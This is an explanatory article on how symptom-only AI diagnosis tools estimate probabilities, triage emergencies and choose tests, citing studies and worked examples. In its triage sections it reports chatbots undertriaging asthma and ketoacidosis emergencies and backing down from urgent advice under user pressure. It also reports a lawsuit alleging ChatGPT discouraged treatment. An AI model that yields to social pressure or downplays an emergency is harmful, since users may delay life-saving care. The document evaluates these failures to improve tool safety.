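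Programs that simply multiply can still rank conditions well, because double counting often exaggerates the top condition's probability without changing which condition ranks first. *MoBayes* (2026) describes an early program of this type that outperformed senior surgeons at diagnosing acute abdominal pain, though it had examination findings as well as symptoms. In *Counting Clues* (2025), a similar method matched a language model at choosing the most likely diagnosis, using only counts of how often diagnoses and clinical terms appear together in large collections of text. A tool's good ranking is therefore no evidence that its percentages are right.

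### The same symptoms in a clinic, an emergency department and an app

The pretest probability depends on who the patient is. Merck Manuals' *Distribution of Test Results of a Hypothetical Leukocyte Esterase Test* describes a urine test with a likelihood ratio of 4.73. If 5% of the women tested have a urinary infection, a woman who tests positive has a 20% chance of having one. If 30% have an infection, her chance is 67%.

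Symptoms work the same way. The next table applies the two chest pain ratios to three groups. The pretest probability for the emergency department is the one used above, and the other two are assumed for illustration.

| Where the person reports chest pain | Pretest probability | If it spreads to both arms | If it is pleuritic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone app | 1% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Family doctor's clinic | 3% | 7.4% | 1.1% |
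| Emergency department | 13% | 28% | 5% |

People reach an emergency department because they, a relative or a doctor thought the pain was serious, and this selection raises the pretest probability. An app's users may include many people with trivial aches, but also some who should have called an ambulance, so their pretest probabilities can't be copied from hospital studies. The app's maker has to follow up a sample of users to find out what they had, which is difficult when, as in the Fitbit study, only 9% report a diagnosis.

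Ignoring the pretest probability is called base-rate neglect. *Medical student syndrome* explains that this happens when someone judges a disease likely because the symptoms match its typical picture, however rare the disease is. If one in 10,000 people with a complaint has a certain disease, a history with a likelihood ratio of 100 (four times that of the urinary combination) raises its probability to only about 1%.

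Likelihood ratios can also change with the setting. Frequent urination had a ratio of 10.3 in the American clinic that saw both urinary and vaginal complaints, but between 1.0 and 1.4 in five studies of women who already had urinary symptoms. In some of those studies, almost all the women probably had the symptom, so it could not distinguish those with an infection from those without. Bent and colleagues describe this as using a symptom's diagnostic power twice. The woman sees a doctor because of the symptom, which helps to raise the probability of infection from about 5% to 50%, and the doctor then counts the symptom again.

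The 96% figure has this problem because it applies a ratio from the mixed clinic, where 12% had an infection, to women whose urinary symptoms have already raised their probability to 50%. The other studies suggest ratios of roughly 1.3 for painful urination, 1.4 for frequency, 1.7 for no discharge and 1.2 for no irritation. Even if these findings were independent, so that their ratios could be multiplied, the combined ratio would be only 3.7 and the post-test probability about 79%. That is close to the 84% of episodes (144 of 172) that cultures confirmed when women with recurrent infections diagnosed themselves. A symptom-only tool can reasonably call a urinary infection very likely in a woman with these findings, but "96%" is too precise and probably too high.

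### The highest accuracy any model could reach

A tool can use only what it has learned from the conversation. Call everything a patient has reported, including age and sex, a symptom picture. When several conditions produce the same picture, the best first answer is whichever condition is most common among people with that picture. It will be right for them and wrong for everyone else. The best possible top-1 accuracy is therefore an average:

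Accuracy ceiling = the sum, over all symptom pictures, of (share of users with that picture × probability of its likeliest condition)

Suppose 1,000 people report exactly the same cough, fever and aches, and 600 have bronchitis, 300 influenza and 100 pneumonia. Nothing in their answers distinguishes one group from another, so no model, however well trained, can exceed 60% top-1 accuracy with them in the long run. A model reaches 60% only by putting bronchitis first every time. If it varied its first answer to match the proportions, it would be right 46% of the time. A list of all three conditions always includes the right one, so its top-3 accuracy is 100%.

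Everyone in the example now takes a swab test for influenza that detects 80% of cases and is correctly negative in 90% of people without influenza. These numbers are invented too.

| What the tool knows | Bronchitis | Influenza | Pneumonia | Best first answer | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symptoms only | 600 | 300 | 100 | Bronchitis | 600 of 1,000 |
| Symptoms and a positive swab | 60 | 240 | 10 | Influenza | 240 of 310 |
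| Symptoms and a negative swab | 540 | 60 | 90 | Bronchitis | 540 of 690 |

With the swab result, up to 780 of the 1,000 first answers can be right, so the ceiling on first-answer accuracy rises from 60% to 78%. Top-3 accuracy stays at 100%, so a tester who measured only that would conclude that the swab was useless.

Top-1 accuracy also ignores how dangerous it is to miss a particular diagnosis. In this example, a tool with the highest possible accuracy never ranks pneumonia first, with or without the swab. A pneumonia test as accurate as the swab would raise the highest possible accuracy only from 60% to 62%, even though pneumonia is the most dangerous diagnosis to miss in these patients.

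Users report many different symptom pictures. If half of them had the one above and the other half had a picture that meant migraine 90% of the time, the ceiling without any tests would be 75%. A better interview can also raise the ceiling. For example, if influenza patients more often say that they fell ill within hours, asking about onset splits one picture into two, and the ceiling rises if the most likely condition differs between them. The ceiling therefore applies to a given conversation, and another conversation with the same patient may have a higher one.

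Benchmark scores don't measure the highest accuracy that symptoms alone allow. Measuring that limit would require many people who gave the same answers and whose diagnoses had been checked. The limit can be much higher for written test cases than for ordinary conversations because the details in test cases are hand-picked. The Fitbit agent scored 43% for its first answer and 73% for a list of five. Overlapping conditions would produce such a gap, but so would poor ranking.

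*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that models report two kinds of uncertainty separately: how much the possible conditions overlap, and how reliable the model's estimate is. A tool that did this well could show a user whether more information is needed or the model can't assess the case reliably. The paper also points out that a 91% and a 54% probability of cancer call for different actions, even though cancer is the most likely diagnosis in both cases.

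### How well language models estimate probabilities

Chatbots readily give percentages when asked. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared two OpenAI models with 553 clinicians who had estimated the chance of disease in short cases, before and after a test result. The correct ranges came from a review of published studies. The table gives the median estimates for four cases.

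| Case | Stage | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | Before the test | 25–42% | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| Pneumonia | Positive test | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | Before the test | 0.2–0.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Breast cancer | Positive test | 3–9% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 50% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | Before the test | 1–4.4% | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
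| Poor blood supply to the heart | Positive test | 2–11% | 11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary infection | Before the test | 0–1% | 15% | 26% | 20% |
| Urinary infection | Positive test | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

The models and the clinicians mostly overestimated the probability of disease. o1-preview did best overall, but its pneumonia estimate started too high, at 70%, and then rose too much after a positive result, to 95%. That rise implies a likelihood ratio of about 8, while the middle of the reference ranges implies about 2.5.

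The urinary case is the most relevant to history-taking. According to AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT outperforms clinicians in post-negative test disease probability*, it concerned asymptomatic bacteriuria, in which bacteria are in the urine but cause no symptoms. All three groups gave almost no weight to the lack of symptoms, which should have kept the probability of an infection low after a positive culture.

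Both models are now old, and a handful of cases is weak evidence. Later studies have mostly tested calibration, which is whether a model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, four in five of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 915 difficult published cases, each with four possible diagnoses. It chose the correct diagnosis in 82.4% of cases, but its average stated probability was 90.8%.

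The model was still right more often when it was more confident. It gave 71% of its answers a probability of at least 0.9, and 91% of those were right, compared with about 61% of the rest. The cases probably make it look more overconfident than it would be with ordinary patients, because the people who compiled them removed cases that language models solved easily and built wrong options from models' past mistakes. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol answered 172 questions from a rheumatology specialty exam. It gave 170 of its answers a probability of at least 0.9, and all 170 were correct. A tool's calibration therefore has to be measured on the people who will use it.

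Models are worse at identifying questions that have no answer, which are common when objective findings are missing. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho included 162 exam questions to which the correct response was "I don't know or cannot answer", and GPT-6 Sol chose that response for 8.6% of them.

The experiments in *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) don't quite support its broader conclusion that models' confidence hardly responds to missing clinical information. In one, the researchers added a warning that details might be incomplete but left the clinical details unchanged, so a model that kept its confidence may have been right to. In the other, they replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". A more direct test would delete the decisive symptom and check whether the stated probability falls.

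Stated probabilities can also contradict each other. If half of a group has a fever, and the chance of a disease is 30% with fever and 10% without, then the chance for the whole group must be 20%. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 for every probability in calculations like this one and found that the answers were often inconsistent. The models' decisions about whether to diagnose a patient also contained information about the true diagnosis that their stated percentages did not. This second discrepancy was small for the strongest models, so their percentages were imperfect but useful summaries of the information behind their decisions.

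Long conversations add a further risk, because the model's earlier estimates become part of the text it works from. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, had a small open model estimate whether intensive-care patients would soon need a ventilator. When they kept each patient's current data the same but raised the previous estimate they supplied from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 percentage points. Strong signs of worsening raised the model's estimate by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26.

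A base rate should change a model's estimate, but an earlier guess about the same patient often rests on evidence that the model will count again. A symptom checker that shows a provisional list at every turn, as one of the Fitbit versions did, could have the same problem. However, the study covered only open models much smaller than the leading chatbots, and its main model predicted ventilation barely better than chance.

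Some developers avoid asking the language model for a probability. In *MoBayes*, the language model handles the conversation and a separate program does the calculation, so anyone can inspect the pretest probabilities and ratios. The separate program can still be badly calibrated. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a similar system for appendicitis in children. It was excellent at ranking patients by risk, but in one group of hospital patients, its calibration figures imply that when it gave a risk of 50%, the real risk was about 5%.

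Developers can often correct such errors by comparing past predictions with what patients turned out to have and rescaling the probabilities. This worked for the appendicitis system, although the researchers checked the adjustment on the same patients they had used to make it. To adjust a symptom-only tool this way, developers would need confirmed diagnoses from its users, and they would have to repeat the adjustment whenever the tool moved to a new setting.

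## Emergencies that symptoms cannot rule out

A report of crushing chest pain is enough for an AI tool to flag a possible heart attack, but the absence of chest pain is not enough to rule one out, because it would be strong evidence only if nearly everyone having a heart attack reported chest pain. Canto, Shlipak and colleagues (2000) studied 434,877 people with heart attacks in US hospitals and found that 33% had arrived without chest pain. These patients were older on average and more likely to be women or to have diabetes. In hospital, 23% of them died, compared with 9% of those with chest pain, probably in part because they sought help later and received less treatment.

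Most people with chest pain have something harmless, such as heartburn or a strained muscle, so a tool is usually right to list a harmless condition first. This also means that a careless tool can look accurate. If 2% of users with chest pain are having a heart attack, a tool that reassures everyone is right 98% of the time. User feedback will hardly reveal the problem, because 49 out of 50 users will find the advice correct.

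Some emergencies also look ordinary at first. Thompson, Ninis and colleagues (2006) reconstructed the course of illness in 448 children with meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can cause meningitis and blood poisoning. Most had only vague symptoms for the first four to six hours, but could be close to death within 24 hours. The well-known signs, such as a stiff neck and a rash of small bleeds under the skin, typically appeared after 13 to 22 hours. Doctors sent only about half of the children to hospital after the first consultation.

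### The findings that decide

For each emergency, the table lists the less urgent conditions that resemble it and how often patients with the emergency lack its typical symptoms. The figures for pulmonary embolism come from Stein, Beemath and colleagues (2007), those for appendicitis from Wagner, McKinney and Carpenter (1996), and those for meningitis from van de Beek, de Gans and colleagues (2004).

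| Emergency | Common look-alikes | Finding that decides | How often typical symptoms are missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart attack | Heartburn, strained chest muscle | Electrocardiogram (ECG) and blood troponin | 33% have no chest pain |
| Pulmonary embolism | Chest infection, pulled muscle, panic attack | CT scan of the lung arteries, or a low D-dimer if suspicion is already low | About a quarter are not breathless, and over half have no pain on breathing in |
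| Ectopic pregnancy | Period pain, miscarriage, ovarian cyst | Pregnancy test, then ultrasound | Roughly half lack a missed period, pain or bleeding |
| Appendicitis | Stomach bug, constipation | Examination and blood tests, usually with ultrasound or CT | In 36%, the pain does not move from the navel to the lower right |
| Testicular torsion | Infection beside the testicle | Urgent examination, sometimes ultrasound, often surgery | Some boys report only belly pain, and small studies disagree on how many |
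| Bacterial meningitis | Influenza, migraine | Lumbar puncture, which samples the fluid around the spinal cord | 56% of adults lack fever, a stiff neck or confusion |
| Sepsis | Influenza, a simple infection | Vital signs and blood tests of organ function | Fever is often absent, especially in older people |

Even the tests used to diagnose a heart attack can miss it early on. An ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity, can be normal at first. Troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, may take hours to rise, so doctors often repeat the test before sending a patient home. A user who reports a normal ECG from this morning could still be having a heart attack this evening.

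D-dimer is a fragment that the body produces when it breaks down a clot. A low level makes a pulmonary embolism very unlikely in someone whose doctor already thought it improbable, but a high level doesn't confirm one, because infection, pregnancy, surgery and old age also raise it. The symptoms of an embolism are easy to attribute to something less serious. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that a man alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening embolism.

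In an ectopic pregnancy, the embryo grows outside the womb, usually in a fallopian tube, which can burst and bleed heavily. A pregnancy test is the only deciding test in the table that people can easily do at home. A tool should suggest one to anyone who could be pregnant and has lower abdominal pain, even if she uses contraception or has had what seemed like a period. If the result is positive, she still needs an ultrasound to show where the pregnancy is.

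Testicular torsion allows the least delay. The testicle twists and cuts off its own blood supply, and the chance of saving it falls quickly after about six hours. Advising a patient to see a doctor the next day is therefore nearly as harmful as missing the condition.

Meningitis shows why a broader rule does not solve the problem. Although only 44% of van de Beek's adult patients had the full triad of fever, stiff neck and confusion, 95% had at least two of four symptoms (those three and headache). A tool that flagged any two would catch nearly all of these patients. But headache and fever together are also common in influenza, so the tool would flag a large share of people who are ill in winter.

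### What it costs to miss fewer heart attacks

Suppose 10,000 people report chest pain to a tool, and 200 of them are having a heart attack. The tool has a sensitivity of 95%, so it sends 190 of the 200 to hospital and misses 10. Its specificity is 70%, so it correctly reassures 6,860 of the other 9,800 and sends 2,940 to hospital unnecessarily. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any condition.

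Of the 3,130 people the tool sends to hospital, 6% are having a heart attack. Of the 6,870 it reassures, one in 687 is. The risk to each reassured person is low, but a tool with many users will reassure a lot of people who are having a heart attack.

The developer can make the tool more or less cautious without changing the information it has about each user. The table compares the middle setting with two others.

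| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Heart attacks missed | Others sent to hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less cautious | 80% | 90% | 40 | 980 |
| Middle | 95% | 70% | 10 | 2,940 |
| More cautious | 99% | 40% | 2 | 5,880 |

Each additional heart attack found comes with more unnecessary hospital visits than the last. Moving from the first setting to the second finds 30 more heart attacks but sends 1,960 more people to hospital unnecessarily, about 65 for each one found. Moving from the second to the third finds only eight more, with about 368 unnecessary visits for each. Reducing missed heart attacks and unnecessary visits at the same time requires better information, either from better questions or from an ECG and a troponin test.

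The balance also depends on who uses the tool. If only 20 of the 10,000 were having a heart attack, the tool at its middle setting would find 19 of them but still send 2,994 other people to hospital. It would find a tenth as many heart attacks, with almost as many false alarms. A maker who copies a threshold from a hospital study will therefore get far more false alarms for each case found than the study did.

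The calculation overstates the share of heart attacks the tool would find, because it counts only people with chest pain. If a third of heart attacks cause no chest pain, as in the US hospitals, then in addition to the 200 in the example there would be about 100 among users who report breathlessness, nausea or faintness instead. If the tool missed all of these, it would find 190 of 300, a sensitivity of 63%.

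### How well chatbots recognise emergencies

Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai began testing how urgently it told people to seek care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added objective findings. They presented each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had given an opinion, and whether a problem such as transport made it hard to get care. For each of the 960 resulting prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct levels from clinical guidelines.

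ChatGPT Health undertriaged 33 of the 64 emergency answers (51.6%), each time recommending seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 answers covered only two illnesses, although news reports presented the result as missing half of all emergencies. The illnesses were a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health undertriaged none of a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery.

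Objective findings did not prevent these errors. The AI sent the ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department in all 16 variants that gave symptoms alone. All five of its errors in that case came when it also had laboratory results, which were only moderately abnormal. In one of those errors, it described the potassium and creatinine levels as reassuring. For the asthma patient, who had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief, it chose too low a level of urgency in 15 of 16 answers from symptoms alone and in 13 of 16 when it also had measurements.

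It also overestimated urgency. In 83 of 128 answers about patients who could safely stay at home, it advised seeing a doctor, though never going to the emergency department. In borderline cases, the recommended level of care changed in 13% of answers when a friend or relative had offered an opinion, compared with 3% otherwise. Most of those changes stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

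The study also covered suicidal thoughts, for which ChatGPT Health can display a banner linking to a crisis line. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes. For one patient who had a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 answers based on symptoms alone, but in none of the 16 based on symptoms and normal blood results, which are irrelevant to the danger.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold and gave a misleading picture of its real-world performance. The prompt did forbid clarifying questions and require a single-letter answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would probably fare no better, because they give less complete information than a physician's vignette.

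Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and circumstances, through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. With the original instructions, 17% of the models' answers to the emergency vignettes undertriaged the patient, and all of these were about the asthma patient described by symptoms alone. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes as a patient might and let the models reply freely, the rate rose to 50%. When the models received the same rewritten messages but had to answer with a letter, it was 21%.

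Every undertriaged free-text reply had advised care the same day. The scale had no level between "24 to 48 hours" and "now", so the language models that scored the replies rated them "24 to 48 hours". The typical reply about ketoacidosis advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be obtained. A physician who reviewed a sample of the replies rated most of them safe and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. Some of the 51.6% therefore reflects disagreement between doctors, although this was one physician against the three at Mount Sinai.

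The retest shows that the headline figure is a poor estimate of how often chatbots endanger people, but not that their advice is safe. A plan that depends on a glucose reading works only if the person owns a meter, understands the instructions and acts on them. In the Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues, participants often failed to identify the right diagnosis even when it had come up in their conversation with the chatbot.

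OpenAI has since changed the model. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or referrals less often than both older models and physicians who had unlimited time to write their replies. The comparison covered 3,500 reviewed responses to representative health conversations. But OpenAI gives no undertriage rate for emergencies, which are a minority of health questions.

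Other recent tests found fewer missed emergencies and many false alarms. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) reports that the chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%), while 97% of all their errors were too urgent. The chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 undertriaged answers, so a low confidence score would not have flagged them. They often identified severe deterioration but treated the absence of suicidal intent or violence as reassuring. The test messages contained all the relevant facts, and most were over 500 words long, which few people in a crisis would write.

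Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, revealed each case in up to three stages. When they told 11 models to be brief, safe and action-oriented, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care at 9.8% of the stages that required it and recommended it at 16.5% of those that did not. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine, recommended urgent care at only 0.5% of the non-urgent stages but missed 56.9% of the urgent ones. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only a third of the time. These rates are rough because only 51 stages were urgent and GPT-5.5 helped build the cases and score the replies.

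Chatbots do well with written cases of several conditions in the table above. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini advised going to hospital in all five emergency cases, including a pulmonary embolism, an ectopic pregnancy and a case of sepsis. The online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's urgent advice line, referred one of the five, a sudden rise in eye pressure, for a phone call with a nurse. But people who write such cases tend to include typical symptoms, so these results don't show how the chatbots would handle a heart attack without chest pain.

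Few studies have tested AI diagnosis on real emergency patients, and the clinic study of Google's AMIE excluded them. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* used the cases of 37 people who came to an emergency department. Physicians judged ChatGPT 4.0's advice unsafe for eight of them (22%), and that of Ada, a questionnaire-based symptom checker, unsafe for five (14%). ChatGPT 4.0 is now several generations old, and 37 patients are too few to rank the tools.

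A tool that recognises an emergency can still fail the user if it later changes its advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India, in which software simulated users with realistic constraints and reactions to urgent advice. The chatbots identified emergencies correctly but then backed down from their urgent advice. A test that scored only the first reply would have missed this, and users might have given the chatbots higher satisfaction ratings for it. The developers corrected the fault before releasing the revised safety features.

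### What a tool can do safely

A tool that cannot rule out emergencies can still recognise many of them and act early. It should ask about danger signs before the rest of the history, so that questions about diet and sleep don't delay help for someone having a heart attack. One convincing warning symptom is enough to stop the interview. The table gives examples.

| What the user reports | What it could be | Advice |
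| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest pressure that does not go away, or sudden breathlessness with sweating or faintness | Heart attack, pulmonary embolism | Call an ambulance now. |
| A positive pregnancy test with pain or bleeding | Ectopic pregnancy | Be assessed today. Call an ambulance if you feel faint or have pain at the tip of the shoulder. |
| Belly pain that has moved to the lower right and hurts more on coughing or walking | Appendicitis | Go to hospital today. |
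| Sudden pain in one testicle | Torsion | Go to an emergency department now, even if the pain eases. |
| Fever with confusion, a stiff neck, or a rash that does not fade when pressed | Meningitis, sepsis | Call an ambulance now. |

Because typical symptoms are so often missing, the tool should not tell someone who answers "no" to every question in such a list that nothing is wrong. It also has to consider the patient's age and medical history. Breathlessness and nausea deserve more suspicion in a 70-year-old with diabetes than in a healthy 20-year-old, and a swollen calf or recent surgery makes an embolism more likely in anyone.

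When Hua and colleagues typed that they felt dizzy and asked what to do, ChatGPT-5.5 told them to sit down and sip water, listed more than a dozen reasons to call 911, went through harmless causes, and only then asked whether they could walk steadily. All of this was relevant, but a dizzy person might have stopped reading before the question about walking, which mattered most. A safer reply would have opened with a short warning to sit down and questions about weakness, speech, chest pain and walking.

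If the answers don't justify emergency care, the tool should give a time limit and name the signs that should bring the person back sooner. "See a doctor if it gets worse" includes neither. For a feverish adult who otherwise seems well, the tool could say: "Check again in four hours, and ask someone to look in on you overnight. Call an ambulance if you become confused, struggle to breathe or develop a rash that doesn't fade." Someone else needs to check because people with sepsis or meningitis may be too confused to notice they are getting worse. The time limit has to suit the condition. Four hours is reasonable for watching a mild fever but would use up most of the time available to save a twisted testicle.

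The tool should keep advising urgent care unless new information changes the medical assessment. A friend's reassurance or the user's reluctance to go is not a reason to change the advice. If the obstacle is transport or cost, the tool can help with that while still advising urgent care.

### The load on emergency departments

This caution also sends many people to emergency departments who don't need emergency care. Hua and colleagues cite research that links crowding with delayed care and worse outcomes, so the 2,940 unnecessary visits in the example could harm other patients. They could also harm the tool's users, because someone it has sent to hospital twice for heartburn may ignore its advice when a later pain comes from the heart.

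Hospitals already accept many false alarms for chest pain. Only about 10% of the patients who come to emergency departments with it have acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks. The tool's 6% is not drastically lower. Some of the 2,940 would have gone to hospital without the tool, so the number of extra visits is smaller. How much smaller depends on what users would otherwise have done, which vignette studies can't measure.

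This defence fails if most of the tool's users are at low risk. In the version of the example with only 20 heart attacks, fewer than 1% of the people sent to hospital would be having one, and a health service could reasonably refuse to support the tool. Its maker could send only users with strong warning signs to emergency departments, and direct the others to a nurse's phone line or a same-day clinic that can do an ECG. That would relieve hospitals only where such services exist and are open, and a clinic that can't repeat a troponin test would still have to send some of these patients to hospital.

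## Choosing the next finding to obtain and telling the user

When symptoms leave a diagnosis uncertain, a tool can still show the user which missing finding to obtain. Someone with a cough, a fever and a 26% chance of pneumonia needs to know whether to get an X-ray, take antibiotics or wait a few days. That choice depends on the probability, how much treatment helps people who have the disease, how much it harms people who don't, and what the test costs.

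### When to wait, test or treat

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the American physicians Pauker and Kassirer combined these quantities into two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat. They reasoned that a test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. If a disease is very unlikely, a positive result is probably a false alarm, and if it is nearly certain, a negative result is probably a miss.

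Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas that amount to the following:

Lower threshold = ((1 − specificity) × harm + test cost) ÷ ((1 − specificity) × harm + sensitivity × benefit)

Upper threshold = (specificity × harm − test cost) ÷ (specificity × harm + (1 − sensitivity) × benefit)

Benefit is what a person with the disease gains from treatment, and harm is what a person without the disease loses from treatment. The burden of the test includes money, discomfort and risk. Benefit, harm and test burden must all be in the same units.

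Suppose a treatment has a benefit of 9 and a harm of 1, and the test has a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 90% and a cost of 0.05. If no test existed, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease exceeded 10%, which is the harm divided by the sum of harm and benefit. The test replaces that single threshold with two:

Lower threshold = (0.10 × 1 + 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 1 + 0.95 × 9) = 0.15 ÷ 8.65 = 1.7%

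Upper threshold = (0.90 × 1 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 9) = 0.85 ÷ 1.35 = 63%

The table checks this by adding up the benefits, harms and test costs for 1,000 patients at three probabilities.

| Probability of disease | Treat nobody | Treat everybody | Test everybody, treat the positives | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0 | −900 | −64 | Wait |
| 20% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,580 | Test |
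| 80% | 0 | 7,000 | 6,770 | Treat |

At 20%, testing is better than treating everyone because it spares 720 healthy people the treatment and misses only 10 of the 200 who need it.

Symptoms often leave a probability between such thresholds. The breathless Swiss patients had a 26% chance of pneumonia, and emergency patients whose chest pain spreads to both arms have a 28% chance of acute coronary syndrome. With the values above, a tool should recommend a test in both cases, which would be more useful than only naming a diagnosis. A woman with painful, frequent urination and no vaginal symptoms has a roughly 79% chance of urinary tract infection, which would be above the upper threshold. Doctors commonly prescribe antibiotics for such patients without waiting for a urine culture.

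Each disease needs its own values, and they change the thresholds considerably. If the test's burden were 0.5, as it might be for an invasive procedure, testing would make sense only for probabilities between 7% and 30%. If the burden were above about 0.77, testing would never make sense. A weak test also narrows the range. A home kit that detected only 60% of cases, but otherwise matched the test above, would have thresholds of 2.7% and 19%. Anyone above 19% should be treated even after a negative result, so the kit would not change the decision.

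Doctors' own thresholds can be far from the calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed estimates for tuberculosis of the lungs. The calculated threshold for treating without further tests was about 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. One likely reason is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. The threshold also varies with the patient's condition. In a study using written cases of hospital patients with HIV, it was 3.4% for an unstable patient and 79.6% for a stable one. A toolmaker should publish the thresholds it chooses, because its users might choose differently.

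The model covers one disease and one test, but a symptom-only tool usually has several conditions on its list. One workable extension is to consider each finding the user could obtain and request only those that could move at least one condition across one of its thresholds. For the tired Fitbit user, a blood count and thyroid tests both qualify, and one blood sample is enough for both.

The order of tests matters mainly for cost. Böttcher and Felder show that if a doctor will treat only when two tests are both positive, the order changes how many people need the second test but not the final decision. It is therefore better to start with the cheaper and safer test, especially if it is seldom positive, which is one reason to do a stool test before a colonoscopy. Their calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which is often untrue of real tests.

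### How well AI chooses findings

To test this skill, researchers hide most of a patient's record and release each result only when the AI requests it. The AI has to decide what to request, interpret the results and know when to stop.

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of how well models diagnose when they must request findings themselves. It used the cases of 2,400 hospital patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). Three models derived from Llama 2 were right in 59% to 68% of cases when they received all the findings at once, but in only 46% to 55% when they had to request them. Even the model that ordered laboratory tests most thoroughly requested pancreatic enzymes, the main blood test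 for pancreatitis, for only 57% of the patients with pancreatitis. All three models are long obsolete, so these figures are useful mainly as a baseline.

A year later, Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) produced much better results on harder cases. It converted 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive ones that each began with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model held the full case file, answered only what the diagnosing model asked, and made up plausible results for tests the original doctors had not done. The researchers also added up the price of every test.

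OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850. Nori and colleagues then had the same model simulate a panel of five doctors, one of whom argued against the leading diagnosis and another of whom objected to poor-value tests. In one configuration, the panel diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an average cost of about $2,400. Ordering tests one at a time instead of in batches also lowered the panel's costs without reducing its accuracy.

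For a symptom-only tool, the next finding to obtain is sometimes another answer from the patient. The clearest example is a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 investigated a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed any hand sanitizer and confirmed it with a blood test, spending $795.

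Twenty-one physicians correctly diagnosed only 20% of the cases they attempted, but they were generalists working outside their usual fields, and the researchers barred them from looking anything up. A more serious limitation for anyone building a public tool is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial illness, so the study can't show how often the system would send someone with a cold for expensive scans.

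Ferber and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) tested MIRA, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, on records of ordinary emergency patients. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes a simulated emergency department in which MIRA questioned virtual patients and chose from more than 85,000 possible actions, including tests, prescriptions and admissions. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, the study used 574 cases covering eight diagnoses, and physicians worked through 311 of them for comparison. MIRA was right in 87.8% of cases and the physicians in 78.1%. The comment lists ten physicians, while Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions a panel of six.

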